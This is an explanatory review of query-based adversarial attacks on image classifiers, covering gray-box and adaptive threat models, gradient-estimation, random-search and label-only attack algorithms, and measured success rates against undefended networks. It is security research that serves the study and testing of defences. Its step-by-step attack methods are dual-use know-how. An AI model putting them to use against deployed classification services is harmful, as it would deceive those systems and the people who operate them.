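# Do gray-box query attacks that beat undefended classifiers also beat defended ones?

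## What is being asked, and what do "gray-box" and "adaptive" mean?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "cat", often with a score for every class, which users read as confidence. Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, set during training. In 2013 researchers showed that a network that labels ordinary pictures well can mislabel the same pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recounts the discovery and takes credit for the name "adversarial examples". NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and mid-2024.

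Many classifiers sit behind an online service, where a customer sends an input and receives an answer. In a query attack, an attacker uses the same service to send many slightly altered versions of one input, and uses the answers to work towards a version that the classifier gets wrong. Score-based attacks use the classifier's confidence scores, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes score-based attacks as typically needing fewer queries and succeeding more often, as one would expect, since the attacker can tell from a score whether a change helped even when the label stays the same.

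Query attacks do well against vanilla classifiers, which have nothing added to resist attack. A defended classifier is one whose owner has changed the training, inputs, outputs or query handling to make attacks harder. The question is how much less successful query attacks are against defended classifiers, if at all.

### Measuring an attack

Suppose a photo service gives a picture of a cat a score of 0.90 for cat and 0.06 for dog. An attacker who wants any label except cat changes the brightness of some pixels and submits the altered picture. The cat score falls to 0.88 and the dog score rises to 0.08, so the attacker keeps the change. The next change raises the cat score, so the attacker drops it. After 700 queries, the service returns 0.47 for cat and 0.49 for dog and labels the picture "dog", although anybody would still call it a cat.

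Two limits decide whether this counts as a success. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to the input. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value move by at most four steps. This is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm. Other papers limit the total Euclidean distance (ℓ2) or the number of altered pixels (ℓ0), and there is no simple way to convert a budget from one norm to another. The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker may make for one input. The same cat attack succeeded with a query budget of 1,000 but failed with a budget of 500.

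More formally, let $x$ be the original input, $y$ its true class, and $f_c(x)$ the score that the classifier gives to class $c$. An adversarial example is an input $x'$ with

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x') \ne y .$$

The quantity that most score-based attacks try to push down is the margin, the score of the original class minus that of its strongest rival:

$$L(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{c \ne y} f_c(x') .$$

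Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) use this definition in *Dashed Line Defense* and count an attack as successful once the margin falls below zero. In the cat picture, the margin fell from 0.84 to −0.02. This kind of attack is untargeted, because any wrong label counts. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label and is harder.

The definition assumes that every picture within ε of a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Goodfellow regards this set-up as a convenient game for basic research but a poor model of practical security, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within ε of anything. Goodfellow prefers a definition that drops the limit on the size of the change and covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Nearly all experiments on query attacks keep the limit, and their numbers can be interpreted only relative to it.

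Studies report results in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker finds an adversarial example within both budgets. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly afterwards. If the classifier labels a share $A$ of clean inputs correctly, and the attack succeeds on a share $S$ of those, then accuracy under attack is $A(1 - S)$. The difference matters when a defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A classifier that is right on 90% of clean inputs ends at 45% if the attack succeeds on half of those, and so does one that is right on 50% if the attack succeeds on a tenth. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) report success rates in *RobustBlack* for this reason.

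A defender would most like to know the share of inputs that the classifier would still get right under any permitted change, but neither number measures this. Djilani and colleagues point out that computing that share exactly is intractable in general, even for very small networks. Each attack gives only an upper bound on it. A classifier that keeps 60% accuracy under one attack may have none left under a better one, so a low success rate may reflect a weak attack, a strong defence, or both.

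The question is how far an attack's success rate falls when it is run against a defended classifier instead of a vanilla one for the same task, with both budgets fixed. A second question is how much of that loss the attacker recovers by knowing more about the defence or building the attack around it. If the rate falls only from 95% to 90%, the defence does almost nothing. A fall to 10% may mean that the defence works, or that nobody has yet tried the right attack.

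### Why the question was open

Attack designers would have answered this question long ago if they had routinely tested their attacks on defended targets. Djilani and colleagues tabulated the experiments behind ten well-known theories of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Five of the ten used targets with no defence. Three more used targets with only a weak form of adversarial training, which means training a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. Those three used training examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters every pixel in a single step. *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that such training gives no protection against attacks that take many small steps. Only two of the ten used targets trained against a many-step attack.

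The experiments are no stricter in the table's other columns. One allowed changes of up to 16/255, four times the limit recommended by RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. Two used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. None of the experiments included a transformer, the type of network that now ranks first on RobustBench.

This table covers theories of transfer, not query attacks, so it is indirect evidence. But Djilani and colleagues make the same complaint about black-box attacks in general, including query attacks. They first tested how well attacks that succeed against vanilla models work against adversarially trained ones. At 4/255, none of the thirteen attacks reached 17% against the trained network.

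Papers that propose defences had left the opposite gap. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) observe in *Beware the Black-Box* that such papers mostly test against white-box attackers, who know everything about the classifier, and give much less attention to black-box attackers, who can't see its parameters. They argue that, unlike in cryptology, a defence that holds against the stronger white-box attacker may not hold against the weaker black-box one, because white-box attacks usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input hurts the classifier most. A defence can hide or scramble the gradient without correcting the classifier's mistakes, which is known as gradient masking. The white-box attack then fails, but an attacker who uses queries instead of the gradient may still succeed.

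Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, read the same fact a little differently. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and run a black-box attack, so they are still at least as strong as a black-box attacker. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the white-box attack was a bad one, and the paper lists this among the symptoms of a defence that only masks its gradients. On either reading, nobody can infer from a published white-box score how the defence will fare against query attacks, so somebody has to run one.

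### What a gray-box attacker knows

NIST uses "gray-box" for attacks between white-box and black-box, in which the attacker has some knowledge of the system. The attacker may know the architecture (the layout of the network) but not the parameters, or the model but not its training data. The attacker may also have data distributed like the training data, or know the features, which are the measurements the system extracts from a raw input. NIST adds that the assumption that attackers know the features matters in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where systems extract features before classifying.

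Individual papers define "gray-box" more specifically, and their definitions conflict. Authors who propose an add-on defence tend to mean an attacker who doesn't know about the add-on. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *DAFAR*, attach a second network that tries to rebuild each input and flags the ones it rebuilds badly. Their gray-box attacker has the unprotected model but doesn't know that anything protects it. They consider this realistic because vendors keep product details confidential. *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018) starts from the same definition but extends it in one variant, where the attacker receives the gradients of the classifier and defence combined. The operator then removes the defence and runs the classifier alone, so the attacker's knowledge is wrong rather than incomplete. Unsurprisingly, the classifier resisted every attack tried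 under those conditions.

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) withholds different information from the gray-box attacker. The defence cleans each input by passing it through an autoencoder, a network that has learned to reproduce normal images and tends to remove adversarial changes. The attacker knows everything about the classifier, and also knows the autoencoders' structure, settings and training set, but not their parameters. MagNet holds a collection of autoencoders and picks one at random. Meng compares this to a cipher that stays safe while the key is secret, and some other defences build in an actual key.

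Other papers define "gray-box" mostly by what the attacker knows about the classifier, not the defence. In the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a gray-box attacker either knows the architecture but not the parameters, or has similar training data but not the weights. *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019) disables some neurons at random, so the defence is part of the classifier. The attacker knows the network's structure and the share of neurons disabled, but not the parameters or which neurons are disabled.

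Li and colleagues say that gray-box attacks "have more than one definition" and describe three from earlier papers before adopting one. The table compares all of these definitions.

| Source of the definition | What the attacker knows of the classifier | What the attacker knows of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The unprotected model | Nothing, not even that it exists |
| *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* | The network | Nothing about the strategy |
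| Guo et al., adopted by Li and colleagues | Architecture and parameters | Nothing about the strategy |
| Taran et al., as described by Li and colleagues | Architecture, training and test data, the label returned for each input; no parameters | Nothing about the mechanism |
| Zheng and Hong, as described by Li and colleagues | Architecture; no parameters | The strategy; no parameters |
| Meng | Everything | Everything except the parameters |
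| *Defective Convolutional Networks* | Structure; no parameters | The share of disabled neurons; not which ones |
| *Beyond Vulnerabilities* | Architecture without parameters, or similar training data | Unspecified |
| NIST | Any of several parts: architecture, parameters, similar data, features | Unspecified |

Different papers can give the same attacker different labels. Liu and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the defence, but Meng would call that attacker black-box. Comparing the two papers' "gray-box" results therefore means comparing an attacker who knows nothing about the defence with one who knows its design.

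Many of the attackers in the table never use feedback from the defended system. They compute an adversarial example using the gradient of a copy of the classifier, then submit it once. If they don't know about the defence, their computation doesn't account for it, and the defence only has to spoil an example made for an undefended classifier. A query attacker who doesn't know about the defence still gets answers from the defended system, so whatever the defence does to the scores or labels affects the search from the first query. Good results against an unaware, offline gray-box attacker are therefore weak evidence of how a defence would do against an unaware attacker who can query the system.

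An attacker who sees only the answers to queries is black-box in NIST's sense. The attacker becomes gray-box by also having, for example, part of the training data, a description of the defence, or a surrogate model (a model that the attacker holds and uses as a stand-in for the target). Authors often still call such an attacker "black-box". Fu and colleagues do so for an attacker who sees only scores but has designed the attack around a known defence, although that attacker is gray-box by the usage of half the table. The term "gray-box" is informative only when the author specifies which part of the system the attacker knows.

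Athalye and colleagues reached this view in 2018 and chose not to redefine the vocabulary again. Instead, they listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness used at test time (its values or only its distribution), and whether the attacker may send queries and what those queries return. They thought a convincing defence must grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access, so it must be tested against at least a fairly well-informed gray-box attacker. Goodfellow made a similar list under the heading "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks".

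Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, turned the idea into a taxonomy that sorts 164 published attacks along four axes. The first is query access, meaning whether the attacker can send queries and adjust the input or must submit it without testing it first. The second is the feedback from each query, which may be the label alone, the scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes. The third and fourth are the quality and quantity of the attacker's auxiliary data. Quality depends on whether the data has no, partial or complete overlap with the distribution the target learned from, and quantity is either enough to train a useful model or not. Pre-trained models that the attacker can download form a sub-axis, because a public model trained on the right data gives the attacker the benefit of data they never held.

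These axes produce 24 combinations, and half of them contain no attack in the survey's table. No attack in the survey assumed plenty of data with only partial overlap. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice, because an attacker can collect any number of roughly similar images from the internet but will rarely get a sample of a company's private training set. Only one attack assumed that the attacker sees just the top few scores, which is what commercial services usually return.

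To see whether that last gap was easy to fill, they adapted Square Attack, a strong score-based method that tries random square-shaped changes, to use only the top class's score. In targeted attacks limited to 100,000 queries, the adapted version clearly beat the existing method for that setting, but SignFlip, which reads only labels, mostly beat both. Extra information helps only if an attack is designed to use it, so an attacker with more information can do worse in experiments than one with less.

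All four axes describe the attacker's knowledge of the target model and of data like its own, but not whether the attacker knows about a defence. The taxonomy therefore works for undefended targets but needs a fifth axis for defended ones, which is the last column of the table above. The dispute over the word "adaptive" is largely about that axis.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In one sense every query attack is adaptive. Javeri and colleagues write of adversaries who "adaptively query the model", meaning that each answer influences the next query. Fu and colleagues set out the standard loop. The attacker starts from the original input, generates a candidate within the perturbation budget, queries it, and keeps the candidate if the margin has dropped:

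$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} x_{\text{new}} & \text{if } L(x_{\text{new}}) < L(x_k) \\ x_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The loop ends when the margin goes negative or the queries run out. It responds to every answer, but the same loop is used on undefended targets and on every defence.

In the other sense, defined by Athalye and colleagues, an attack is adaptive if it is built after the defence has been completely specified and takes advantage of knowledge of that defence. The only restriction is the agreed threat model (what the attacker knows and may do). If the defender then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and a new one is needed. Javeri and colleagues also report tests against "adaptive attacks" in this second sense in the same paper, so readers have to work out from context which sense is meant.

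An experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how the two differ. Their target was a defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which leaves the predicted label alone but changes the scores so that, over certain ranges, the margin an attacker observes rises while the real one falls. The standard attack loop reacts to each answer, so these scores mislead it. Fu and colleagues added one rule to the loop. When the search has made no progress for a set number of steps, it switches to keeping candidates that raise the observed margin, and when that stalls too, it switches back. Against AAA-sine, the version of the defence meant to resist such tricks, the added rule lowered accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

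Both attackers saw the same kind of scores and adjusted to them, but the second also had an idea of how the defence works. The rule needs none of the defence's numerical settings, so an attacker who merely suspected something like AAA could try it and risk only some wasted queries. Here at least, knowing the design helped the attacker most, and hiding the parameters would not have helped the defender.

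Mahmood and colleagues use "adaptive" in a third way. Their adaptive attacker relabels some of the original training data by querying the defended classifier, then trains a surrogate on the result. The attacker runs white-box attacks on the surrogate and submits the resulting examples to the target. The study varies the amount of data available to the attacker from 1% to 100% of the training set. It compares this attack with a "pure" attack, in which the surrogate is trained on the original labels without querying the defence. The adaptive surrogate does adapt to the defended classifier, because it learns some of its behaviour. But the procedure is the same for all nine defences tested, and an attacker could follow it without knowing which defence was in place. By the standard of Athalye and colleagues, it is a gray-box attack with knowledge of training data, and it isn't adaptive.

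The word "adaptive" is best reserved for the second sense, since the first excludes nothing. Goodfellow explains why the distinction matters by asking who moves first. If the attacker commits to a method and the defender then responds, the defender usually wins by training on the attacks or filtering them out. If the defender goes first and the attacker can respond, defence becomes extremely difficult, which Goodfellow calls the main reason the problem remains unsolved. Testing a new defence against an older query attack is a version of the first case, even if the attack adjusts itself as it runs.

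Even a sincere attempt at an adaptive evaluation can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks, and got past all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need careful tuning to the specific defence. Fu and colleagues mention a 2021 tool that automates part of the work, though like most of this research it mainly concerns white-box attackers. "Adaptive" is therefore also a matter of degree, and when a defence survives its own designers' adaptive attack, we don't know how strong that attack was.

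How much an attacker knows and whether the attack is adaptive are separate matters, though the terms are often conflated. NIST places adaptive attacks under white-box attacks, and Liu and colleagues treat "adaptive" and "white-box" as synonyms. But *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) tests a "strong gray-box" attacker that it assumes is non-adaptive, and Fu and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker who sees only the classifier's scores.

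### Which attackers the evidence covers

The question has no single answer for "gray-box attacks" because the two kinds of knowledge vary separately. The answer depends on the pairing in the table, and changing one kind of knowledge while holding the other fixed can change the result completely. In two of Meng's results, the attacker knew the classifier fully, but knowledge of the defence differed. MagNet labelled none of the adversarial examples correctly when the attacker also had the autoencoder's parameters, and 80% when the attacker didn't know which autoencoder was in use. These are old figures from gradient-based attacks, and Athalye and colleagues cite a paper by Carlini and Wagner, from the same year as Meng's, whose title describes MagNet as not robust. The figures still show how much a result can depend on hiding one item. For AAA, hiding the design made a 20-point difference in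 accuracy.

Knowledge of the classifier can matter too. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, attackers who started from surrogate models did better against defended targets when the surrogates were also robustly trained.

Query experiments cover only some of the pairings. They best cover the attacker who knows nothing about the defence and does not adapt to it. Djilani and colleagues test two versions of this attacker against adversarial training. One uses only the model's answers (Square Attack and SignFlip), and the other also uses a set of ready-made surrogate models (BASES and TREMBA). Mahmood and colleagues test an attacker who has training data and can collect labels from the defended system, mostly against defences that transform the input or combine several models. When defences of that type rely on a secret key or random choices, Meng's case also applies, in which the attacker knows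 the defence's design but not the key or the random choices.

The most important distinction is between attackers who ignore the defence and attackers who plan for it. Fu et al. and Javeri et al. each test both kinds against defences that alter the returned scores. Stateful defences, which record past queries and react to suspicious patterns, need the same two tests, but there the attacker is limited mainly by how many queries can go unnoticed. With malware detectors and similar systems, the attacker may also know the features or their statistics, a kind of knowledge that has no close counterpart for photographs.

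The attacker that a careful defender should probably fear most is also the least studied. This attacker has query access, a decent surrogate and similar data, knows the defence's design, and has built the attack for it. Fu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that adaptive attacks in black-box settings remain "largely underexplored", and even fewer studies cover such attacks when the attacker also has data and surrogates.

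## How do query attacks beat an undefended classifier?

For an undefended image classifier, an adversarial example almost always exists within the usual perturbation budgets. In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) ran a white-box attack on four undefended networks that classified MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet photographs, and it succeeded on every image. An attacker who sees only the classifier's answers therefore has to search for such an example, and query attacks differ mainly in how they search.

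### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier uses two features, and its margin is a weighted sum of them with weights 2 and −1. For the input under attack the margin is 1.2. If the attacker changes the features by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the margin becomes

$$L(x + \delta) = 1.2 + 2\delta_1 - \delta_2 .$$

Each feature may change by at most 0.5. The attacker does best by lowering the first feature and raising the second by 0.5 each. The margin then falls by 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5, to −0.3, and the classifier gets the input wrong. For any linear classifier with weights $w$, the largest possible fall under an ℓ∞ budget is $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which the attacker achieves by moving every feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The attacker therefore needs to know only the signs of the weights.

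Three queries reveal those signs. The original input returns a margin of 1.2. Raising only the first feature by 0.1 gives 1.4, and raising only the second by 0.1 gives 1.1. The attacker can therefore reduce the margin by lowering the first feature and raising the second. A fourth query, which moves both features by 0.5 in those directions, returns the wrong label. If ε were 0.3, the margin could fall by only 0.9, so the attack would fail however many queries it used.

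A neural network's margin is roughly linear only over small changes, so an attacker can use the same procedure on a network by repeating it from each new point.

### Estimating the gradient

Testing one feature at a time is too expensive for pictures. As Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) note in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, it would take 536,406 queries to get a single gradient for a 299-by-299 colour picture, two for every colour value. The usual alternative is to change all the pixels at once in a random direction $u_i$, see how much the margin changes, and average over $m$ such directions. Javeri and colleagues give the standard estimator, where $\mu$ is a small step:

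$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \mu u_i) - L(x)}{\mu}\, u_i .$$

The fraction is the slope of the margin along $u_i$, so directions in which the margin rises steeply count for more in the average. In the two-feature example, take the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) with a step of 0.1. The queries return 1.3 and 1.5, so the slopes are 1 and 3. The average of 1 × (1, 1) and 3 × (1, −1) is (2, −1), which is exactly the weights. With far fewer directions than pixels the estimate is crude, but it still tends to point towards a higher margin, and the attacker moves the other way:

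$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t - \eta\, \hat g(x_t)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the result back within the perturbation budget if it falls outside. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to the nearest permitted value. Ilyas and colleagues also replace the estimate with its sign, so every pixel moves by the same amount.

The attack estimated each gradient from a population of 50 points. It was tested on Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet network, with a random target class for each picture. At an ε of 0.05 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1), 99.2% of these targeted attacks succeeded within the limit of a million queries. A million queries would have cost about $2,400 at one commercial service's prices at the time. Later methods in this family save queries by reusing information. Bandits, for example, carries its gradient estimate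 from one step to the next and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

### Random search

Random search, the loop that Fu and colleagues set out, needs no gradient estimate. The attacker keeps a change only if it lowers the margin. In the two-feature example, an unlucky attacker might start at the worst permitted point, with the first feature up by 0.5 and the second down by 0.5, where the margin is 2.7. Reversing the first change lowers the margin to 0.7, so the attacker keeps the reversal. Reversing the second lowers it to −0.3, and the attack succeeds in three queries. A change that didn't lower the margin would have used one query, and the attacker would have discarded it.

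The method's efficiency depends on which changes the attacker tries. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) observed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually move every pixel by the full ε, up or down, so their attack tries only changes of that kind. The attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour channel by ε. At every later step, the attacker picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to ε above or below the original, and queries the classifier with the result. For a 224-by-224 picture and a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink on a fixed schedule to about 3.

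Squares suit convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small square filters. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of altered pixels, a roughly square patch fully contains the largest number of filter positions, which gives it the most chances to disturb the filters' output. The attack's opening stripes are surprisingly strong by themselves. On VGG-16-BN, an undefended ImageNet network, the median number of queries was 1, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures.

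Random search uses only the direction in which the margin moved, not how far it moved. It can make progress with each query, while a gradient-estimating attacker uses dozens of queries before taking a step. Suya and colleagues conclude from their survey that gradient-free methods tend to do better at a fixed perturbation budget, especially in the ℓ∞ norm, and that gradient estimation does better when the aim is to find the smallest possible perturbation.

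### Searching with labels alone

When a service returns only a label, almost every small change to the original picture gets the same label. The label is informative only at the decision boundary, where a tiny change flips it. Decision-based attackers therefore usually start from a picture that the classifier gets wrong, even if it is far outside the perturbation budget, and bring it closer to the original.

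Ilyas and colleagues developed an early attack that estimates scores from labels alone. It adds random noise to a picture many times and uses how often the classifier still returns the target label as a substitute for that label's score. In targeted attacks, the method worked on 90% of pictures but took a median of 2.7 million queries, compared with 49,624 for an attacker who could see the top class's score.

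HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, is far cheaper. The attacker blends the original with random noise until the label changes, then runs a binary search between the blend and the original to find a point $x_t$ just on the wrong side of the boundary. Next, the attacker queries $B$ copies of $x_t$, each displaced slightly in a random direction $u_b$, and computes

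$$\hat g(x_t) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b ,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the displacement and $\phi$ is +1 if the classifier gets the copy wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The average points away from the boundary, deeper into the region of wrong answers. The attacker takes a step in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and then runs another binary search back towards the original. Over many rounds the point moves along the boundary to places closer to the original picture. The first round uses 100 displaced copies and later rounds use more, so an attacker with a budget of 1,000 queries gets only a few rounds.

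Chen and Gu's RayS attack searches for the direction in which the original picture is closest to the boundary, without using the gradient or walking along the boundary. It tries only directions in which every pixel moves up or down at the same rate. To test a new direction, the attacker reverses the change in one block of pixels and queries the classifier once, at the shortest distance to the boundary found so far. If the classifier is correct at that point, the attacker discards the new direction. If it is wrong, a binary search measures the new, shorter distance. The blocks start large and halve in size at each stage.

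In the two-feature example, suppose the current ray lowers both features. The margin falls by 1 per unit of distance, so the ray meets the boundary at a distance of 1.2, outside the budget of 0.5. Flipping the second sign gives a ray along which the margin falls by 3 per unit. One query at a distance of 1.2 along this ray returns the wrong label, and the binary search then finds the boundary at 0.4. This is within the budget, so the attacker has an adversarial example without having seen a score.

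Most recent label-only attacks in the ℓ∞ norm refine this idea. ADBA compares two candidate rays, which takes fewer queries than measuring each one precisely. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which starts from a better first ray. It computes that ray from how much the picture varies at each spatial frequency, which takes no queries. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, DPAttack's first ray met the boundary at an average distance of 0.078, compared with 0.518 for the all-up ray that RayS starts from.

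### Help from surrogate models

An attacker with a surrogate model can calculate its gradient exactly without querying the target. Suya and colleagues call attacks that combine a surrogate with queries "hybrid" attacks. In some, the attacker uses the surrogate to choose a starting point or a smaller set of directions to search. In others, the attacker uses the target's answers to improve the surrogate, for example by training it further, and then relies on transfer.

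The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose the attacker's surrogate in the two-feature example has weights (1.5, 0.3), so the sign of the second weight is wrong. Following the surrogate, the attacker lowers both features by 0.5. The target's margin drops to 0.7, so the adversarial example doesn't transfer. But the attacker only needs to reverse the change to the second feature, and the next query succeeds.

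Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that hybrids, which combine queries with a surrogate model, performed best. MCG was the best score-based attack, closely followed by PRGF, another hybrid, and CISA was the best decision-based attack. Square Attack was the best random-search method without a surrogate.

These rankings favour attackers who start with more resources, such as a surrogate model. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that counting only the queries saved ignores the resources needed to train the surrogate, which are substantial for ImageNet. Liu, Zhang and colleagues add that surrogates help much less when their architecture differs from the target's, such as when the surrogate is a convolutional network and the target is a transformer. Comparisons between papers can also mislead. One paper claimed to beat an older attack, but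 the claim no longer held after Suya and colleagues gave the older attack surrogates.

### Why 150,000 dimensions are not too many

A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 values, each of which the attacker may raise or lower, so guessing the directions at random would be hopeless. Liu, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for how many random sign patterns an attacker would have to draw to get one even slightly aligned with the gradient (a cosine similarity of 0.1). For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have only 3,072 values, the formula gives about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ patterns for a 50% chance, if its unknown constant is 1.

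Feedback lets an attacker keep each improvement instead of having to get everything right at once. On a linear classifier, finding the signs one by one would take roughly one query per value, or about 150,000 queries, but real attacks often need only a few hundred.

Much of the remaining gap closes because the attacker can get many signs wrong and still succeed. If all the weights of a linear classifier have the same size, getting a share $p$ of the signs right lowers the margin by $2p - 1$ times the largest possible fall. In the two-feature example, the attacker needed a fall of more than 1.2 and the largest possible was 1.5, so both signs had to be right. With 150,000 pixels, the attacker has more signs to find, but many tiny effects add up, so the largest possible fall can be many times the margin. If it is ten times the margin, getting more than 55% of the signs right is enough. Liu,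 Zhang and colleagues cite evidence of this from SignHunter, a score-based attack that estimates gradient signs. Recovering the signs of only the top 20% to 30% of gradient components was enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Attackers can also move neighbouring pixels together, because their gradients tend to be similar. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how much this structure helps by removing parts of Square Attack and running it on an undefended ResNet-50. The attack took 393 queries on average with scattered pixels, independent random signs and a random start, and 73 with squares of uniform colour and a striped start. Both versions succeeded on every picture. Structure therefore cut the number of queries about fivefold, but even without it the attack needed only a few hundred for a picture with 150,528 values. This suggests that the tolerance for wrong signs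 matters more than the structure, at least on an undefended network with an ε as large as 0.05.

Higher-dimensional inputs still take somewhat more queries to attack. Chen and colleagues calculate that the number of queries HopSkipJump needs should grow only with the logarithm of the dimension. In their experiments, however, it converged quickly on MNIST but was still improving after 25,000 queries on ImageNet. They suspect that both the number of pixels and the smoothness of the boundary affect how quickly it converges.

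### How often the attacks succeed

Javeri and colleagues provide recent figures for score-based attacks on undefended networks. They used 1,000 test images per dataset, a budget of 1,000 queries and, for the ℓ∞ attacks in this table, an ε of 0.05. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, and the other two networks are convolutional.

| Attack | Undefended target | Success rate | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
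| Square Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.38% | 112 |
| SignHunter | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 98.97% | 230 |
| Bandits | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 98.03% | 186 |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99.47% | 134 |
| Bandits | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 87.05% | 252 |
| Bandits | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 76.46% | 320 |

Square Attack also did slightly worse on the transformer, at 97.90%. Zheng and colleagues likewise found, across many attacks, that ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network, were more resistant than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They attribute this to smoother decision boundaries. They also found that images far from the boundary took more queries to attack, whichever method they used. Because undefended networks differ in how well they resist attacks, a fair test of a defence compares the defended classifier with an undefended one of the same architecture.

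In the ℓ2 norm, Square Attack's success rate on the CIFAR-10 network was lower, at 87.76%, with a mean of 466 queries. But the ℓ2 budget was 1.0, and changing all 3,072 values by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 2.8. The ℓ2 attack could change the image much less, so its lower success rate isn't evidence that it searches badly.

A larger query budget helps slow attacks most. When Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries against an undefended ResNet-50 at the same ε, Bandits succeeded on 98.6% of pictures, compared with the 87.05% Javeri and colleagues measured with 1,000 queries. Square Attack had little room to improve, and its failure rate with 10,000 queries was 0.0%.

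Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured how often label-only attacks succeeded against an undefended ResNet-50 at several query budgets, again with an ε of 0.05. Each success rate comes from 200 pictures, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
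| 200 | 17.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At 1,000 queries, DPAttack's success rate comes within two percentage points of Square Attack's on the same architecture, and its mean of 131 queries per success is about the same. The results come from different papers and different images, but they suggest that hiding an undefended network's scores, which gave it a lot of protection against older label-only attacks, now gives it very little.

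The HopSkipJump column is harder to accept. Chen and Gu also found a low success rate for it on ResNet-50, 19.9% with 10,000 queries, compared with 99.8% for RayS. But when Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump, their own attack, on a 50-layer ResNet, the median distance was 0.017 after only 5,000 queries, so at least half of the pictures were well within 0.05. They used different pictures (100 from ten classes) and perhaps different settings, but neither seems enough to explain the gap. Both low figures come from papers that propose a competing attack, so they may understate what a well-tuned HopSkipJump can do.

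The average number of queries can also mislead, because it counts only successful attacks. In Chen and Gu's ResNet-50 test, HopSkipJump had a lower median than RayS (183 queries versus 296) because it succeeded only on the easiest fifth of the pictures.

An attack needs many more queries when the perturbation budget is smaller. In tests by Chen and colleagues on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance fell from 0.057 after 1,000 queries to 0.017 after 5,000, so getting about three times closer took five times the queries. After 20,000 queries it was 0.007. Targeted attacks were harder, with a median distance of 0.219 after 5,000 queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on Tencent's commercial image-labelling service, which may have had its own defences. Raising the perturbation budget ε from 0.05 to 0.1 increased ADBA's success rate from 33% to 56% and DPAttack's from 75% to 97%.

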